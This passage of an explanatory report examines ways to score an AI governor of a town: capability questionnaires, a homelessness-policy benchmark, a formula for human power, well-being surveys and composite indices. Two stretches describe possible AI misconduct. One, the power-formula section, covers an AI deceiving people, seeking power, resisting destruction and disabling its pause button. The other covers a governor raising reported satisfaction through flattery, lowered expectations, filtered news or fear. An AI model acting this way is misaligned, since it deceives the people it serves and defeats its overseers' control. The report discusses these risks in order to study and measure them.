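An evaluator can see who voted, but not which nonvoters could have voted and chose not to. This hardly matters for some functionings. Almost no parent would turn down the chance for a child to survive, so child mortality is a good guide to whether parents had that chance. But many people freely abstain from religious practice, friendship or political activity, so low rates of these could mean either repression or lack of interest.

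Health economists have tried asking people directly what they are able to do and be. The best-known questionnaire is ICECAP-A (ICEpop CAPability measure for Adults). *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* describes how Al-Janabi and colleagues built it in Britain. They interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives and drew five attributes from the answers: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. They then held 18 more interviews to settle the wording. Each attribute has one question with four possible answers. Two of the questions read roughly as follows.

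| Level | Stability | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | I am able to feel settled and secure in all areas of my life | I can have a lot of love, friendship and support |
| 3 | … in many areas | … quite a lot |
| 2 | … in a few areas | … a little |
| 1 | I am unable to feel settled and secure in any areas | I cannot have any |

*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* notes that the phrases "I am able to" and "I can have" are meant to direct people towards their opportunities. A hermit with loving relatives should therefore choose level 4 for attachment. But he could instead answer based on the life he has, and no one could tell from his answer sheet.

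The evidence that the wording works is modest. In a survey of 418 British adults, *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* found that scores differed between health and income groups as expected and tracked people's sense of their own freedom slightly better than measures of health or happiness did. But scores did not differ between people in deprived areas and people in comfortable ones. This may be because some residents of deprived areas are comfortable, but adaptation would produce the same result, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

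Adaptation can distort ICECAP-A scores because they still rely on what people say about themselves. *Braving the waves*, which used ICECAP-A in seven European countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, classes capability well-being as a subjective measure. A widow who thinks her illness is normal may also think she is able to have about as much security as anyone else.

The questionnaire has gaps too. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that the questionnaire's developers wanted to capture what people value and leave out things that merely help people get it, such as income and health, so none of its five questions covers whether the respondent can get enough to eat. Researchers who adapted the questionnaire for China also replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", according to *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*.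 That study had to score Chinese parents with British weights because no Chinese ones existed. Sen expected this kind of difficulty in taking a list from one society to another.

Simulations can also show whether residents have opportunities they don't use. An evaluator can copy a simulated town, instruct one resident to get food or have a law repealed, and count how often the attempt succeeds. In the GPT-5-mini town in Emergence World, this test could have shown whether the residents starved because they couldn't get energy or because they never tried. Emergence AI says they failed to take the actions that would have saved them, which suggests that they never tried.

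If so, a score made only of capabilities might have rated that town quite well until its last residents died. Capability is the better measure for things people might reasonably choose to go without. But few people choose to die of hunger, and an evaluator who sees a population doing so should suspect that something is wrong. Survival and nourishment therefore belong in the score as functionings.

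### Capabilities in a test of homelessness policy

In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Nussbaum's list to study which policies language models would choose for homeless people. Their benchmark has 170 scenarios: 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and 10 with no particular location. The researchers wrote the first scenario with local experts, and GPT-4.1 generated the others for people to review. In each scenario, a charity must choose between four policies, each tagged with the capability or capabilities it mainly restores.

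In one Barcelona scenario, the city has 24 million euros to spend. It could build 92 small flats from shipping containers, buy permanent flats in cheaper towns nearby, offer 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or fund a resident-run land trust that would save the neighbourhood's gardens.

Six models, from the small Granite 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, picked and ranked policies in the 160 city scenarios. All six are old by late-2026 standards. Apart from Granite, any two models chose the same top policy about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Their written justifications were similar, scoring 0.71 to 0.84 for closeness in meaning. Their full rankings agreed less, scoring 0.31 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. Four policies make six pairs, so these scores mean two models typically put four or five of the six pairs in the same order.

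Le Coz and colleagues infer that the models have learned to give similar reasons while weighing the options differently. They may be right, but we can't tell from the two sets of numbers, because they are on different scales. Any two paragraphs about container flats in Barcelona will be somewhat similar, whatever they recommend.

Two experts from each of three cities ranked the policies in ten local scenarios and in the ten general ones. The table compares their local rankings with GPT-4.1's. Choosing at random would match an expert's top choice 25 per cent of the time.

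| City | Same top choice: GPT-4.1 and experts | Same top choice: the two experts | Ranking agreement: GPT-4.1 and experts | Ranking agreement: the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Le Coz and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But each city had only ten scenarios, so a single different answer from one expert would remove GPT-4.1's five-point lead in Johannesburg. The Johannesburg experts' full rankings were also much closer to each other's than to GPT-4.1's. The more important result may be that experts from different cities shared a top choice on the general scenarios only a third of the time, which supports Sen's view that no outsider can settle local priorities from a list.

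The experts and GPT-4.1 also favoured different capabilities. Experts leaned towards practical reason and affiliation, with policies such as skills training and peer support, while GPT-4.1 leaned towards life, bodily health and bodily integrity. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the expert favoured grants to turn buildings into housing, and GPT-4.1 favoured a monitored car park. Le Coz and colleagues tested only one model, but if newer models share this leaning, an AI governor might keep people safe and do much less about their isolation.

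To compare the effects of the policies, Le Coz and colleagues simulated three of the Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. They used an existing simulation with 80 agents and ran it in one-hour steps over two simulated months. A table of numbers records how far each of 11 actions, such as going to a reception centre or begging, satisfies each of 14 needs. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, read each policy and adjusted a few entries in the table by at most 0.03.

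GPT-4.1's choices did slightly better than the expert's. The largest difference was in belonging in the first scenario, where GPT-4.1's policy raised the average satisfaction of homeless agents by 0.021 and the expert's lowered it by 0.036. In the second scenario, the two policies never differed by more than 0.003.

The benchmark is about capabilities, but the simulation measures how well agents' needs are met. Its 14 needs come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's categories (physiological, safety, belonging and esteem). An agent's score for each need is its current level of satisfaction, which is a functioning (something achieved). Political participation, practical reason and play aren't among the 14 needs. "Freedom" is, but an agent satisfies it by acting, and begging adds as much (0.4) as investing in education. An agent would score no higher for having many good options it hadn't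 used.

The levels are also hard to believe, because even with no policy, homeless agents averaged about 0.96 out of 1 on safety needs and 0.79 on physiological needs. The results also depend on DeepSeek-R1's guesses about what each policy would do, since it translated every policy into small changes to the table. The results are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 chose better than the expert.

### A formula for human power

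Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have proposed a formula that measures opportunities. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they suggest that an AI system should try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't need to know which goals anyone has. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive a revised version of the formula from explicit axioms and link it to Sen's approach.

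Earlier researchers had used a quantity called empowerment, which measures in bits how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, whether or not that influence is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals. One assistant lets the person reach any of them. Another blocks all four and offers seven switches that do nothing of interest. An AI that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, because they give the person 9 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.7 bits under the first assistant.

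Heitzig and Potham therefore start from goals. For a person $h$, a possible goal $g$ and a state of the world $s$, capability is

$$C_{h,g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if nothing more can happen and } g \text{ does not hold} \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_{h,g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen if the person were pursuing $g$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes slow success count for less. The result is roughly the probability that the person would reach the goal if she tried. For the goal of being fed, it is close to 1 for the woman who is fasting and close to 0 for the woman in the famine.

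The person's power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. If we ignore delay, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, which lead to four different outcomes in total, can reach any one of them with a probability of at most one half, and so has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits.

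A third formula combines people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The AI then favours actions that keep $P$ high over time but does not maximise it, because Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some aspects of power. They tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, although nobody had told it what the goal was.

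**Inequality.** The AI has to count everyone, because helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the set-up, the bystander had less influence than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds.

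In the formula for $P$, people with little power count the most. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and $\xi = 1$. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so $P = 0$. If the AI removes one person's only choice, that person's term rises from ½ to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however many options the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last binary choice.

The protection weakens as the population grows. If 1,000 other people have 1 bit each, the AI can take away one person's last choice and more than make up for it by giving everyone else just over 0.1 per cent more options. Heitzig and Potham prove that the last choice is safe against gains to at most $2^{\xi}-1$ others who start with 1 bit each, so protecting it against 1,000 of them requires a $\xi$ of about 10. They remark that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but $\xi = 1$ is far too weak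 for an AI that governs a city.

The formula gives every possible goal the same weight instead of using a list like Nussbaum's. This makes it less paternalistic but open to an objection from Sen, who thinks the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than the option to vote. Heitzig and Potham could reply that political power makes many other goals achievable and so counts many times in the sum. But one vote in a large election almost never changes the result, so the formula would give the right to vote very little value.

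The designer still has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If the goal set includes 500 kinds of breakfast and three kinds of government, the score will mostly reflect people's choice of breakfast. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximizing this sort of power could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

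Heitzig and Potham list several other dangers. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or gain more power for itself than for the people it serves. It would probably prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help, and in some cases it might disable its own pause button. Its estimates of people's power also depend on its model of how they behave. If the model exaggerates how easily people could get what they want, the AI will overestimate their power and have little reason to help them.

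## Measuring how people say their lives are going

Capability measures rely on an evaluator or a formula to work out what a person could do and be. Asking people how their lives are going is more direct. Surveys of subjective well-being cover satisfaction with life as a whole, day-to-day feelings and a sense of purpose. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked about all three since April 2011. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives the Office's questions, which are roughly as follows.

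| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays? |
| Sense of purpose | To what extent are the things you do in your life worthwhile? |
| Daily feeling | How happy did you feel yesterday? How anxious did you feel yesterday? |

People answer each question with a number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). One person's answers can differ a lot. The mother of a newborn may have been tired and anxious yesterday and still find her life very worthwhile. A governor that kept everyone amused all day might score well on yesterday's happiness but poorly on people's sense of purpose. Analysts use life satisfaction most because it lets respondents weigh everything together.

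Another common question is Cantril's ladder, whose wording appears in *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022). Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top step is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom step is the worst. They then say which step they are on.

### The WELLBY

A WELLBY, short for well-being year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. If a policy raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years, it produces 1,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs. The Treasury values each one at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the policy's benefit is worth £5.2 million.

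The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the Treasury's existing value for a year of life in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumed that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead. A healthy year is then worth seven points, and £70,158 ÷ 7 is about £10,000. There is little evidence for setting that level at 1. A small British study put it at about 2, which would raise the estimate to about £11,700.

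The higher estimate comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. On the 0–10 scale, satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. For small changes, one point is therefore equivalent to average earnings of £30,673 divided by 1.96, or about £16,000 of income.

British officials still use these figures. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) kept the WELLBY and referred readers to separate well-being guidance for the WELLBY's value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, did not commit to updating that guidance when an MP asked in June whether the government would.

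The WELLBY would be convenient for scoring an AI governor because it measures the benefits of a new clinic and a quieter street in the same unit. It also treats a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9, which assumes both that the steps on the scale are the same size and that it is fair to value them equally.

### Why people's answers deserve weight

The best argument for asking people is that they know things about their lives that nobody else does, and that the governor is affecting those lives. The gardener who stays at home can still rate her life at 9. Her answer reflects whatever she cares about, including things no designer thought to list.

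Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether the numbers people give for their feelings predict what they do. The test addresses a sceptic who may reply that the numbers are made up, since happiness has no units. They used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. For each person, they compared satisfaction with a job, home, partner or health in one year with whether the person had changed jobs, moved house, separated or gone into hospital by the next.

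In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted events such as a house move or job change better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education, employment and family size. Many of the margins were tiny. For house moves in Germany, satisfaction accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variation and the set of facts for 8.9 per cent. For job changes in Britain, the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent. More strikingly, the chance of leaving rose fairly evenly with each step down the satisfaction scale, as it would if people spaced their answers evenly.

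This is good evidence that the answers carry information, at least in three rich countries. But Kaiser and Oswald could only run their test because people were able to leave. In a town where the governor assigns every home and job, a resident who rates her housing at 2 can't leave it, so an evaluator loses the main outside check on her answer.

### Getting used to hardship

If people quickly lower their hopes to match what they can get, their reported satisfaction will recover after a governor makes their lives worse, even if their lives don't improve.

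Some serious hardships keep people's ratings of their lives low. HM Treasury's review of the evidence found that unemployed people rate their lives about half a point lower than people in work, and that the gap lasts as long as the unemployment does. "Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data" (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) found that when Germans fell into poverty, their satisfaction fell and stayed low while they remained poor. People tend to recover from the death of a spouse within a few years, but that seems to be a real improvement in how their lives are going, and a score should record it.

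These studies compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, so they can detect a loss but not a deprivation that has lasted since birth. The widows near Calcutta whom Sen discussed may never have had decent medical care, in which case their satisfaction could not have fallen from losing it. An evaluator should take a fall in satisfaction very seriously but be more cautious about treating high satisfaction as proof that people have what they need.

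### Whether anyone can average the answers

A score for a whole population usually requires an average, and averaging treats the answers as amounts. *A Happy Probability* (2024) cites the *World Happiness Report*, which ranked Finland first in 2023 with an average of 7.8. But survey answers may be only ordinal, meaning they rank people without showing how far apart those people are.

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that ordinal answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

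| Town | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if labels are 1, 2, 3 | Average if labels are 1, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Town F wins with the usual labels and town E wins with the labels 1, 4 and 5, even though people's answers are the same. The second set of labels would be right if escaping unhappiness mattered three times as much as going from pretty happy to very happy. That is a reasonable view, and the answers can't be used to refute it. The ranking would stay the same under any labels that increase with happiness only if one town had at least as many people as the other who are pretty happy or better, and at least as many who are very happy.

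Statisticians often try to get round the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and using the answers to estimate its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Bond and Lang show that this works only if both groups have exactly the same spread. If $H$ is a person's happiness on the assumed scale, then $e^{cH}$ puts everyone in the same order for any positive $c$, and its average is

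$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{cH}\right] = e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The spread now raises the average. If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger spread, group 2 comes out ahead whenever

$$c > \frac{2(\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

The transformation $-e^{-cH}$ likewise reverses the ranking when the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread. Bond and Lang used plausible transformations to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research. They also consistently found that different groups use the scale differently.

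One reply is to compare medians instead of means. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that relabelling the answers doesn't change a ranking by median, as long as they stay in order. In the example, the median resident of F is very happy and the median resident of E is only pretty happy, so F always ranks higher. Comparing medians is mathematically sound but a poor basis for scoring a governor. F's median would be the same if its two unhappy residents were starving, so a governor scored on the median could neglect almost half the population.

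Another reply uses the time people take to answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, describe this proposal by Liu and Netzer, who note that people answer faster when their feelings are far from the borderline between two answers. Response times therefore give some information about how happy people are within each answer category.

Kaiser and Lepinteur's own reply is that an evaluator needs to worry only about relabellings that match how people really use the scale. They asked people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, with the gaps as they had understood them when rating their lives. They measured unevenness as

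$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest standard deviation possible}}$$

so that $C$ is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole line. Among the 883 people who passed checks for attention and comprehension, $C$ averaged 0.17. Asking people how they use a scale is one more self-report, but other methods gave similar results. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which produced a $C$ of about 0.14.

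In the example, the labels 1, 4 and 5 have a $C$ of 0.5, and any relabelling that puts E ahead needs a $C$ above 0.2. F's lead would therefore survive the average amount of unevenness, but only just. (The comparison is rough, because Kaiser and Lepinteur measured $C$ on a scale with eleven answers rather than three.)

They then re-ran the regressions in 73 published papers, which gave 28,522 estimates of how things such as income or unemployment relate to well-being. The papers had reported only 5,322 of these, and the rest mostly concerned background characteristics such as age and education. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign. With a realistic $C$ of up to 0.2, about 25 per cent can, but almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level can.

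Bond and Lang are right that ranking average survey answers requires an assumption about the spacing between points on the scale, but the assumption that they are roughly evenly spaced now has decent support. An evaluator can therefore put some trust in a large, precisely measured difference between two governors, but should check whether a small one remains after a few modest changes to the numbers assigned to the answers.

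Exchange rates between income and other influences on life satisfaction are much less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the amount of income equivalent to being unemployed changes substantially even under modest relabellings of the satisfaction scale. The Treasury's higher estimate for the WELLBY also depends on how much income raises satisfaction, so a governor that used it to trade money against well-being would be relying on the weakest part of the evidence.

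### Asking about several parts of life

The Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele asks people about their own lives in six domains, with two questions per domain, each answered from 0 to 10. His approach falls between asking a single satisfaction question and using a list of capabilities. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) explains that he treats five of the domains as good in themselves and the sixth, financial security, as a means of sustaining them.

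| Domain | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life; usual happiness |
| Physical and mental health | The respondent's rating of each |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether activities are worthwhile; understanding one's purpose |
| Character | Doing good in hard situations; giving up happiness now for more later |
| Social relationships | Contentment with relationships; whether they are as satisfying as one would like |
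| Financial security | Worry about monthly bills; worry about safety, food or housing |

The Global Flourishing Study asks these questions and many others. According to *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, its first wave covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, including Argentina, Egypt, Tanzania and Japan. The polling company Gallup did most of the fieldwork in 2023. *The Global Flourishing Study* describes nationally representative samples and a plan to survey the same people every year for five years, which would let researchers see how people's lives change as well as how good they are at one time.

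In the first results, Indonesia had the highest average flourishing score, at about 8.1 out of 10, and Japan had the lowest, at about 5.9. Richer countries did not generally do better, and several middle-income countries scored well on meaning and relationships. Across the sample, flourishing was roughly level between the ages of 18 and 49 and higher among older people. Married people, people who regularly attended religious services, and people who remembered good relationships with their parents tended to report more flourishing. These are correlations, and adults who are doing well may remember their childhoods more fondly.

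Indonesians may really be flourishing more than the Japanese, or the Japanese may be more reluctant to give themselves a 9. Asking twelve questions instead of one doesn't settle this, because that reluctance could affect all twelve answers. The survey is more useful for showing which part of life has changed in one place. If a governor's housing policy broke up old neighbourhoods, life satisfaction scores might hardly change while relationship scores fell.

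The financial questions would also pick up some deprivation that the ICECAP-A capability questionnaire misses, because one of them mentions food. But none of the twelve questions is about whether people have a say in decisions. *Cohort update* quotes a definition of flourishing that includes the contexts in which a person lives, but a governor could silence its critics without lowering any of the twelve answers. The health ratings are also self-reports, like those of the widows near Calcutta.

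### When the governor can talk to the people it governs

An AI governor could raise people's reported satisfaction without improving their lives. Human governments have long tried to do this with speeches and propaganda, but they have had to address everyone in much the same way. An AI governor might talk privately with every resident every day and learn what sways each of them. If developers train it to raise reported satisfaction, it has a reason to use what it learns to change people's answers.

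The closest experimental evidence is about sycophantic chatbots, which readily agree with users. In the three-week main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three chatbots or to no chatbot. One chatbot supported the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. All three ran on GPT-4o.

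People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and felt better understood. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). The two groups did not differ in general mood or in how much time they spent with others.

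The drop in social satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. They attribute the drop to the chatbot raising people's standard for feeling understood. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points in the flattered group.

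The neutral chatbot makes this a better test of flattery than some earlier work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an 800-person experiment that compared a flattering chatbot with one told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A difference between the two could come from the criticism as easily as from the flattery. But as Ruan and colleagues note, Ibrahim and colleagues mostly report comparisons with the neutral chatbot, so their results provide less evidence about whether flattery leaves people worse off than having no chatbot.

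A governor's score can depend heavily on which question the evaluator asks. Here, an evaluator who asked people what they thought of the chatbot would have ranked the flattering one first. Asking about their general mood would have shown no difference, and only a question about other people would have shown any harm. Satisfaction with government services, like the 92 per cent that the Emirati cabinet reviewed, is an opinion of the provider, so it is the kind of figure flattery is most likely to raise.

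Letting residents choose how their governor talks to them probably wouldn't help. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one.

The trial does not show that flattery can raise life satisfaction. It also involved chatbots with no power over anyone, and the researchers had instructed one of them to be agreeable. Nobody has yet tested a governor trained for years to raise a satisfaction score, which might find much more effective methods or might find that flattery stops working.

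**Lowered expectations.** Cantril's ladder asks people to compare their lives with the best and worst lives they think possible for them. If they did this exactly, each answer would be

$$\text{answer} = 10 \times \frac{\text{life} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

This is the goalpost formula from the start of the report, but each resident sets her own goalposts. Suppose a resident's life is worth 4 on some fixed scale, and she thinks the worst life open to her is worth 0 and the best 10. She answers 4. If the governor persuades her that the best she can hope for is 5, she answers 8, even though nothing else about her life has changed. The life satisfaction question doesn't mention a best possible life, but people probably still judge their lives partly against their hopes.

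A governor could lower people's hopes by filtering out news from better-run towns, or by kindly advising them to accept their situation. Banning such advice outright would be a mistake, since a grieving or incurably ill person sometimes needs it.

Evaluators can check for lowered standards with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used them in a 2004 article in the *American Political Science Review* to compare how much say people in China and Mexico had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, but they also rated the imaginary people higher. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, Mexican respondents ranked above Chinese respondents.

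An evaluator could ask residents every year to rate the life of the same imaginary man, who eats one meal a day and has never been asked his opinion. If their rating of his life rises from 3 to 5 and their ratings of their own lives also rise, they may simply expect less.

Fear can inflate survey answers. A resident who depends on the governor for food or housing, and thinks it reads the survey, has good reason to answer 9. Political scientists have measured a similar effect with list experiments. They show half the respondents a few harmless statements, and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view of it.

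In "Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?" (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in China. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 per cent. People may be less guarded about their own happiness than about the ruling party, but under an AI governor a low rating of one's life could easily look like a complaint.

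The method protects people only if they believe nobody can work out what they think. That may be hard to believe in a town where the governor also handles everyone's messages, so an evaluator would need to collect answers through a channel the governor can't read.

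## Combining several dimensions into one number

An evaluator who counts deaths, tests what residents can do and asks them how their lives are going has several indicators. To combine them into a composite index, the evaluator chooses goalposts, the minimum and maximum values that put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averages the results. Both steps determine how much hunger, for example, a governor can make up for with good schools.

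### Where each scale starts and ends

The best-known composite index of how people are doing is the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations Development Programme has published it since 1990. In 2010 the programme changed the type of average it uses and the goalposts, which are the minimum and maximum values used to scale each component. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, list the new goalposts. Both worked in the office that produces the index, which Klugman directed.

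| Indicator | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 83.2 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 13.2 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 20.6 |
| National income per head | $163 | $108,211 |

A country with a life expectancy of 51.6 years is halfway between the goalposts, so it scores 0.5. The index combines the two schooling figures into one education score. For income, it uses the logarithm, on the reasoning that extra money does less for people who already have plenty. Every doubling of income therefore adds about 0.11 to the income score, whether from $500 to $1,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000.

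The top goalposts are the highest values any country had reached since 1980. Before 2010, the index gave no credit for exceeding fixed upper limits. The old practice has some merit for scoring an AI governor. A governor that already provides everyone with enough to eat shouldn't be able to raise its score by providing twice as much, and a cap prevents that.

The bottom goalposts matter more. Klugman and Kovacevic suggest treating them as subsistence values, below which a society wouldn't be expected to survive. A life expectancy of 20 years fits that description. Many evaluators use the worst value in their data instead, which is easier but makes each score depend on what else is in the comparison. A town's score for order could rise because the study added a more violent town.

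For something harmful, such as crime, the evaluator turns the scale round, so that no crime scores 1 and the worst value scores 0.

### How far a gain can make up for a loss

Most of the averages in use belong to one family, the generalized mean. For $n$ scaled indicators $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with equal weights, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^{\,p} + x_2^{\,p} + \dots + x_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

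The evaluator chooses $p$, and lower values give more weight to the lowest indicators. At $p = 1$ the result is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ indicators together and takes the $n$th root. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, the result approaches the smallest indicator.

Suppose three towns have scores for nutrition and schooling.

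| Town | Nutrition | Schooling | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean gives all three towns the same score, even though the people of J have excellent schools but no food. All the other means give J a score of zero.

The family also has a simple exchange rate. If indicator $i$ falls by a small amount, indicator $j$ has to rise by about

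$$\left(\frac{x_j}{x_i}\right)^{1-p}$$

times as much to keep the score the same. In Town H, schooling is four times as high as nutrition. A small loss of nutrition therefore needs an equal gain in schooling under the arithmetic mean, a gain four times as large under the geometric mean, and one sixteen times as large under the harmonic mean. If nutrition slipped from 0.20 to 0.19, schooling would have to reach 0.81 under the arithmetic mean and 0.84 under the geometric. Under the harmonic mean, even perfect schools would not be enough.

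The minimum allows no compensation between dimensions, because the score equals the worst indicator and ignores the rest. A governor in Town H could let schooling fall from 0.8 to 0.2 without lowering the score. The score would also rest on one measurement, so an error in the nutrition survey would make the whole score wrong.

Klugman and Kovacevic argue for the geometric mean as a compromise. People can often make up for a lack in one area with strength in another. For example, a person with a disability that affects communication does better with more education or with money for assistive equipment. But access to school is of little use to someone who is starving.

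The geometric mean is a milder compromise than it sounds, because doubling one indicator always makes up for halving another. A town that scores 0.2 for nutrition and 0.8 for schooling ties with a town that scores 0.4 for both. The penalty becomes severe only when an indicator gets close to zero, and the evaluator chooses what level counts as zero.

### What the Human Development Index pays for a year of life

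Until 2010 the HDI was an arithmetic mean of its three dimensions. Critics had complained for years that this let income make up fully for short lives. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, writes out the old and new versions, with $I_{LE}$, $I_S$ and $I_Y$ for the scaled values of life expectancy, schooling and income:

$$H_{old} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(I_{LE} + I_S + I_Y\right) \qquad H_{new} = I_{LE}^{1/3} \times I_S^{1/3} \times I_Y^{1/3}$$

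Martin Ravallion, who then directed the World Bank's research group, objected almost at once. Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income that would leave the index unchanged if people lived a year less. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculates this price for each country. It was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3 per cent of average income there, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's score.

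The price follows from the goalposts and the geometric mean. If income per head is $y$ and life expectancy is $L$, losing a year of life lowers the life expectancy score by a fraction $1/(L-20)$ of itself. An extra dollar raises the income score by a fraction $1/(y\ln(y/163))$ of itself. Under a geometric mean, equal percentage changes cancel out, so

$$\text{price of one year of life} = \frac{y \,\ln(y/163)}{L - 20}$$

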